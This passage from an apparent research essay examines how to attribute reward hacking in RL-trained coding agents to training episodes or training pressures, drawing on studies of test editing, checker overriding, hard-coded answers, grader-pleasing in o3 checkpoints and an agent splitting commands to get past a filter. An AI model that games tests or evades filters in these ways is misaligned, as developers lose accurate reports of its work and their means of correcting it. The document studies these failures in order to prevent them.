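They conclude that leave-one-out is better suited to pruning because it measures the effect of changes to the full dataset. Pruning by leave-one-out did beat pruning by Shapley values, but removing trajectories at random beat both. They also argue that Shapley values identify toxic data, since training on the bottom 30 percent alone was unstable. That is hard to reconcile with the pruning result, because removing toxic data should have helped. Training on the top 30 percent also gave a worse return than training on a random 30 percent, −78,169 against −58,840. Poor estimation may be part of the problem, since 80 percent of the evaluations behind the Shapley values used a single training step in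 place of full training.

In a training loop, it isn't clear what $v(S)$ should mean. Suppose $S$ contains the second exploit but not the first. Under replay, we can train on the second exploit alone, though the agent might never have produced it. Under resampling, an agent that didn't learn from the first exploit may do something else in round two, so there may be no second exploit to include. In an appendix, Rege refers to an obstruction for semivalues, the family of averages that includes Shapley values, but doesn't state or prove a theorem about it. He says the obstruction concerns actual occurrences in adaptive training and doesn't apply to every use of Shapley values in reinforcement learning. For example, one existing method values a fixed dataset for training a model of the environment, where every subset is well defined.

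We can avoid the problem by treating types of episode as the players. For each set of types, we train from the start and let the model learn only from cheats of those types, averaging over seeds. With two types, downloaded solutions and edited tests, this takes four sets of runs. Suppose the trained model cheats on 90 percent of tasks if it can learn from either type or both, and never cheats if it can learn from neither. Each type then gets a Shapley value of 0.45. This divides the credit sensibly, but 0.45 doesn't predict the result of any intervention, because blocking one type changes nothing and blocking both lowers the cheating rate by 90 points.

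## Which definition answers which safety question?

A developer who discovers that a coding agent cheats on its tests may need to explain how it happened, retrain the model, patch it, or change the filter on a run that is still going. Each task calls for a different comparison, and a number that is right for one can be misleading for another. Six questions cover most of what an investigator would ask. For each one, we have to choose the unit, how to treat later data, which random choices to average over, and the target.

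### How this model learned to cheat

If we ask how this model acquired the habit, step by step, we need the recorded history, including chance events. We leave the later data as they were, average over nothing, and measure the habit itself at successive checkpoints. This gives a running account of the recorded changes rather than a counterfactual.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide such an account. They use the Price equation, with which biologists describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Here the population is everything the policy might write. Let $s$ score how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

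$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s],$$

with both terms averaged over the policy before the update. The first term is positive if the update makes attempts with the trait more likely. The second covers changes in the score of the same attempt. It is zero for anything we can read off the text, because an attempt that edits the tests does so whichever checkpoint wrote it. In the exploit example, the first update multiplies the probability of an exploit by 5.5 and that of honest work by 0.5. The covariance is $0.1 \times 5.5 - 0.1 = 0.45$, exactly the recorded step.

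Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model trained with GRPO to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Most of the training runs included hints from a user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Summed over 100 updates, their estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in how strongly wrong hints swayed the model. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement confirms that they sampled enough answers but is not evidence about causes. Each answer was a single letter, whereas a coding agent's $\omega$ is a product of thousands of token ratios, which would make the estimate much noisier. The estimates are for whole updates, so dividing an update's effect among its episodes takes a further step, such as the one-round scores of Hu and colleagues.

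Resampled retraining would be the wrong choice here. In the 50-round run that starts at 0.1, it gives the first exploit an effect of only 0.006, because the agent would have rediscovered the exploit anyway. An investigator might conclude that the habit came from somewhere else, even though the update on that first exploit raised the probability by 0.45.

### Whether one lesson made the difference

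Resampled retraining fits the question of whether this model would lack the habit if it had not learned from this episode. The unit is one occurrence of the episode, and we average over everything that follows its prefix. The target should be a yes-or-no property, such as whether the final policy cheats on more than a tenth of tasks. Under replay, the answer will tend to be "no" for any habit that took hold, because the model relearns it from the later cheats in the log.

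The word "this" causes some difficulty. The prefix effect compares two averages, while the investigator has a single model that did end up cheating. Suppose a share $a$ of continuations end up cheating if the model learns from the episode, and a share $b$ if it doesn't. Among the runs that cheat with the lesson, the share that would not have cheated without it lies between

$$\frac{a-b}{a} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-b}{a},$$

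where we replace a lower limit below 0 with 0 and an upper limit above 1 with 1. With the earlier shares of 60 and 40 percent, the range was too wide to be useful. For $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, it runs from 0.89 to 0.95. So if the lesson almost always leads to the habit, the answer hardly depends on how we pair the random numbers of the two runs. To find out, the investigator has to spend some of the retrainings on runs that keep the episode. That is tempting to skip, since it looks like repeating what already happened.

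### Whether a new run would cheat again

Now suppose the developer plans to discard the model and train another one without such episodes. The new model will generate its own attempts from the first batch on, so episode 500 of the old run will not exist in the new one, and "without episode 500" has no meaning there. The developer can carry over only a rule, such as skipping every attempt that edits the tests, and a rule defines a type of episode.

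The luck that led up to episode 500 won't repeat in a new run either, so we have to average over whole runs instead of the continuations of one prefix. In the three-round example, the first exploit has a prefix effect of 0.58, but blocking every exploit in whole runs lowers the final probability by only 0.156 on average, because most new runs don't find the exploit in three rounds. A developer who used the first number would expect almost four times the rule's actual benefit.

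The experiment should also use a rule the developer can enforce. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of exploits and the agent starts with a 0.1 probability of exploiting on each attempt. Over 50 rounds of one episode each, the agent would still learn from at least one missed exploit in 39 percent of runs, compared with 99.5 percent without a filter. With 500 attempts per batch, about five exploits would get through in the first batch, and the filter would only delay the habit.

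Whole-run averages need many seeds, because training can end in very different places. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a coding agent with a penalty for cheating and repeated the training with ten seeds. With the penalty's weight at 0, seven runs ended up hacking, two collapsed and one stayed honest. With a weight of 10, two ended up hacking, one collapsed and seven stayed honest. That looks decisive, but if the penalty had no effect, a split this uneven in the number of hacking runs would still occur about 7 percent of the time. And since three of the ten unpenalized runs didn't end up hacking, a developer who adds a filter, retrains once and sees no hacking has learned very little. (A penalty also does more than a filter, because the model learns to avoid what it attempted.)

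Zhong (2026) reports a more extreme case in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong had a small chat model rate its own answers during GRPO training and used the ratings as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with two ways of asking for the rating used in 30 runs each. One run produced a Party loyalist, another produced hyphenated word salad, and a third learned to declare that its draft deserved "a full Band 10/10". These results show how far chance alone can take a policy that generates its own data, although Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward probably diverges more than one with a fixed grader.

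Chance may affect the outcome less when the dataset is fixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. They tested whether different learning schedules could produce a better-behaved model from the same narrow fine-tuning, and found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. We would expect this contrast with Zhong's runs if the feedback loop amplifies chance, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that it does.

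Many reports don't include enough runs to tell. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier method for preventing reward hacking, mostly used single seeds. According to its documentation, the software can produce different results from run to run even with a fixed seed.

### Whether an edit would remove the habit

Retraining is expensive, so a developer may prefer to patch the finished model by cancelling what the episode contributed. But even if the model would have lacked the habit without the episode, subtracting the episode's contribution may not remove the habit, and no comparison of training histories can show whether it would.

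Suppose two programs implement the same exploit-learning agent, but one stores the agent's probability of exploiting the test and the other stores the log-odds. Both move the probability halfway to 1 after each exploit. The programs behave identically in every possible run, so replay, resampling and every other definition except subtracting the recorded parameter change give them the same scores. In the run that started at 0.001 and exploited the test in the first episode and all 50 later rounds, the first episode has a resampled effect of 0.95 in both programs. Subtracting that episode's recorded parameter change at the end of the run lowers the first program's probability to 0.50. In the second program, it lowers the log-odds from about 35 to about 28, and the agent still exploits the test essentially every time.

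We have to test the edited model directly because neither counterfactual run would have produced it. For example, training the finished model against the transcript of one cheat might suppress the habit even if hundreds of other episodes would have taught it anyway.

For this question, the unit is a specific edit, and the comparison is between the finished model and an edited copy. Neither model generates further training data, and the only randomness is in the test attempts. The target should include the agent's ability to repair bugs, since an edit can stop the cheating by making the agent less capable. It should also include a relapse test, in which the developer resumes training for a few batches and measures cheating again.

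*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to run the relapse test. The researchers fine-tuned models to be misaligned, then tried to realign them. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers normalized the data while preserving its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Apparent realignment can therefore depend on superficial features of the data used to produce it.

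### Which attempts to stop before the next update

During a run, the developer must decide which episodes in the current batch the model should learn from. The current policy is given, and the later data don't exist yet. We want to know how the next update would change the disposition, so a one-round score covers the right period, and the developer can compute it without retraining.

The usual mistake in filtering out cheats is to measure each episode's effect on reward, as most one-round scores do. A successful cheat earns reward, so a filter that discards episodes that lower expected reward will keep it, and might even discard honest attempts from the same batch. To catch cheats, the score has to measure an episode's effect on cheating, and the developer should remove the flagged attempts before computing the group's advantages.

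Stopping an exploit is most useful when exploits are rare. GRPO gives a successful exploit an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but only +0.38 if there are seven. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the same pattern as a rich-get-richer effect, in which exploring a high-reward action once steers later learning toward it. In that toy model, when two ways of completing a task earn the same reward, training can also amplify whichever one the policy favored at the start, so an exploit can spread without earning more than honest work.

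If a monitor can recognize a cheating episode from its transcript, the developer can drop that episode without any attribution. Attribution scores would be more useful for episodes that look harmless, such as the honest one from which an agent learned to split its commands over several lines and so get past a filter. But the harm from that episode comes through the data the agent collects later, so a one-round score would miss it. To detect it, the developer has to let the altered policy collect data for a few rounds, as in Rege's limited-depth targets.

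### Which episodes make a rare disaster more likely

An outcome can be rare because few training runs lead to it or because one model produces it on very few tasks, and these two cases need different targets.

For the first kind, we use resampled retraining and check whether the final policy crosses a severe limit, since the average tendency to cheat can miss this risk. This requires many runs. If learning from an episode raises the chance of a severe outcome from 1 to 2 percent, we need about 1,200 runs where the policy learns from the episode and 1,200 where it doesn't for the difference to be twice its standard error.

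The investigator can save runs by splitting the path to the outcome into steps. In the example that starts at 0.001, the agent has about a 5 percent chance of finding the exploit in 50 rounds. The investigator can plant the discovery in several branches and see how often they end badly. If 60 percent do, this route accounts for about 3 percentage points of risk. The method only covers routes that someone thought to plant.

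For the second kind of rarity, suppose an episode raises the chance of a destructive action from one in a million tasks to one in 100,000. A test with 200 tasks will almost certainly find no destructive actions either way. But if the model handles 100,000 tasks, the chance of at least one rises from 10 to 63 percent. The target should be the chance of at least one destructive action over the expected amount of use.

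The choices for all six questions are as follows:

| Question | Unit | Later data | Randomness | Target | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what path did this model acquire the habit? | Recorded updates and their episodes | As recorded | Fixed | The habit at each checkpoint | Resampling hides a lesson that the agent would have relearned |
| Would this model lack it without this lesson? | One occurrence | Newly collected | Prefix fixed, the rest averaged | Whether the final policy passes a limit | Replay lets recorded cheats teach the habit again |
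| Would it return in a new run without such episodes? | A type of episode | Newly collected, with the rule enforced | Averaged over whole runs | Share of new models with the habit | A score for one old episode doesn't predict the effect of a rule |
| Would cancelling the contribution remove it? | An edit to the finished model | None, except in the relapse test | Averaged over test attempts and relapse runs | Cheating, ability and relapse after the edit | A necessary cause in training may be useless as a patch |
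| Which episodes should be stopped now? | An episode in the current batch | None yet, or a few rounds | Current policy fixed, any later rounds averaged | Change in cheating | A score based on reward keeps successful cheats |
| Which episodes make a rare disaster likelier? | An occurrence, or a type for future runs | Newly collected | Averaged over many continuations or runs | Chance of a severe outcome | An average effect can be zero while the risk grows |

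### Choosing what to measure

Most attribution experiments in reinforcement learning use either expected reward or a single test score as the target. A policy's disposition can change a great deal while that target stays the same.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could cheat by overriding the program that checked their answers. It then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where they cheated differently, by hard-coding answers to the visible tests. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the cheating rate on HumanEval rose from 0.03 to 0.17 during reinforcement learning. An investigator whose target counted only overridden checkers would have missed this spread.

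Combining many behaviors into one score can hide an episode's effect. If skipping some type of episode made a model less deceptive but more sycophantic, the combined score might not change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model on eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, with about 400 questions per behavior. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different profiles. They trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences between profiles could be due to chance.

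They also took three precautions that would help with attribution. They left out test questions from the domain of the fine-tuning data, to measure the wider effect separately from the trained behavior. For most datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. And they measured capability, coherence and refusals alongside misalignment. The last precaution is necessary because a collapsed model, like those in Jiang and colleagues' runs, may not cheat, but that doesn't make it honest. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* likewise warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

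A larger set of tests lowers the risk of missing something but raises the risk of false alarms. With eight independent behaviors and a 5 percent false-positive rate for each, an episode that did nothing would still appear to change at least one of them 34 percent of the time. Investigators should choose the main target in advance and treat changes in the others as leads to confirm with new runs. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a much larger set of more than 50 benchmarks to see whether reinforcement learning on beneficial behavior carries over to other situations.

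Sometimes even a broad set of behavior tests can't distinguish the dispositions we care about. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. To separate them, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. The study fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. The study then measured how much the copies' behavior differed.

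They applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints' tendency to side with the grader also trended upward during training.

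Simpler measurements might not have shown the change. On the same team's reward-seeking tests, two checkpoints from the o3 lineage reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. An investigator who tracked those rates would see almost no difference between the checkpoints, and so would have no change to attribute.

The contrastive test also takes a lot of compute to use as a target, because every policy needs two extra fine-tunings on about 20 million tokens each. The documents can also change the model in unintended ways. Both versions made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. We could use such a test on a few dozen retrained models, but not to score every episode in a log. A practical approach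 would be to shortlist episodes with a measure that is easier to compute, after checking on saved checkpoints that it rises and falls with the contrastive test's results.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, because a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but never in ordinary chat. Any disposition used as a target needs to be tied to a range of inputs in the same way, since an episode can strengthen cheating in one setting without affecting it in another.

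### Whether one episode is the right unit

The o3 result also raises the possibility that no particular episode was responsible. If the tendency to side with the grader grew a little with each of many thousands of attempts, every definition will correctly give each episode an effect too small to measure. The cause would then be something about the training as a whole.

Soubki and colleagues varied how often the hints in training were right, from 10 to 90 percent. When hints were right at least half the time, the final models followed almost every wrong hint. When hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the final models were hardly swayed by them. Yet each run used 1,600 questions, so even the 25 percent condition included about 400 with a correct hint. An attempt in which the model followed a correct hint and earned a reward could look the same in the 25 percent condition as in the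 50 percent condition. With four possible answers, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, while one that is right half the time is much better. The conditions therefore differed in the correlation between following hints and getting rewards, which no single transcript contains.

Diversity is another property of this kind. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of training, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because specific tricks work only in some environments, while thinking about what earns reward can help in all of them. In the model, even a policy that rarely reasons this way at first will end up doing so if the training is varied enough. Deleting one episode leaves the variety almost unchanged, so a leave-one-out test would not identify any episode as the cause. To test the hypothesis, we would need to train on several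 mixtures of tasks and average over seeds.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues address causes at this level in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), asking which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to address the root cause. A developer can change a pressure, for example by fixing a grader, whereas knowing that episode 500 mattered doesn't by itself suggest what to change in the next run.

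Højmark and colleagues also report an experiment with a broader unit. They compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. This is evidence about the effect of training on a type of behavior, which is the kind a developer needs before retraining.

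The trend in o3 may not be general, since all of the checkpoints came from one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so we can't yet say which difference explains the results.

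Single episodes are still the right unit for some habits. The first exploit in the run that starts at 0.001 had a resampled effect of 0.95, and an investigator who looked only at the overall mixture of tasks would have missed it. The recorded account of the trait can help distinguish these habits from others. If most of the increase comes from a few updates, and checkpoints from just before them almost never show the behavior, it makes sense to look for a responsible episode. If the increase is spread over hundreds of updates, an experiment on types or mixtures is a better use of the compute.

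### The case for one default definition

Using a separate set of choices for each of the six questions is a lot to expect of researchers who have barely begun to compare their methods. A shared default would make results comparable, and there are two serious candidates.

Replay is more practical than resampling. Two teams with the same complete log and the same conventions should get the same number. With derivatives, an investigator can score every episode in a run, which would take too much compute by resampling. For a first pass over a log with a million attempts, replay may be the only option.

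Resampling, Rege's primary target, fits the word "influence" better because it counts everything the episode led to. Researchers who adopt it also lose nothing on fixed datasets, where it reduces to averaged replay. Its errors are easier to notice because too few resampled runs produce wide error bars, while replay can reproducibly assign exactly zero influence to the episode that started a habit. If we had to choose one definition for claims that an episode caused a disposition, we would choose resampling from the prefix.

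But Rege's paper also contains the best argument against having a default. He warns that researchers can make category mistakes when they compare methods without checking that the methods answer the same question. He lists eight other families of methods, and none lets the altered learner collect all of the later data. He doesn't conclude that they are wrong. Some approximate his target over a short window, and others answer different questions, such as how sensitive an evaluation is to one record.

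A default would hide this distinction from the people who rely on the results. A developer may want to know whether to retrain the 50-round agent without exploits. Under the default, the first exploit has an effect of 0.006 and each later one has a smaller effect, so the developer may decide that exploits had little to do with the habit. But retraining with every exploit blocked would lower the agent's final tendency to cheat by about 0.89.
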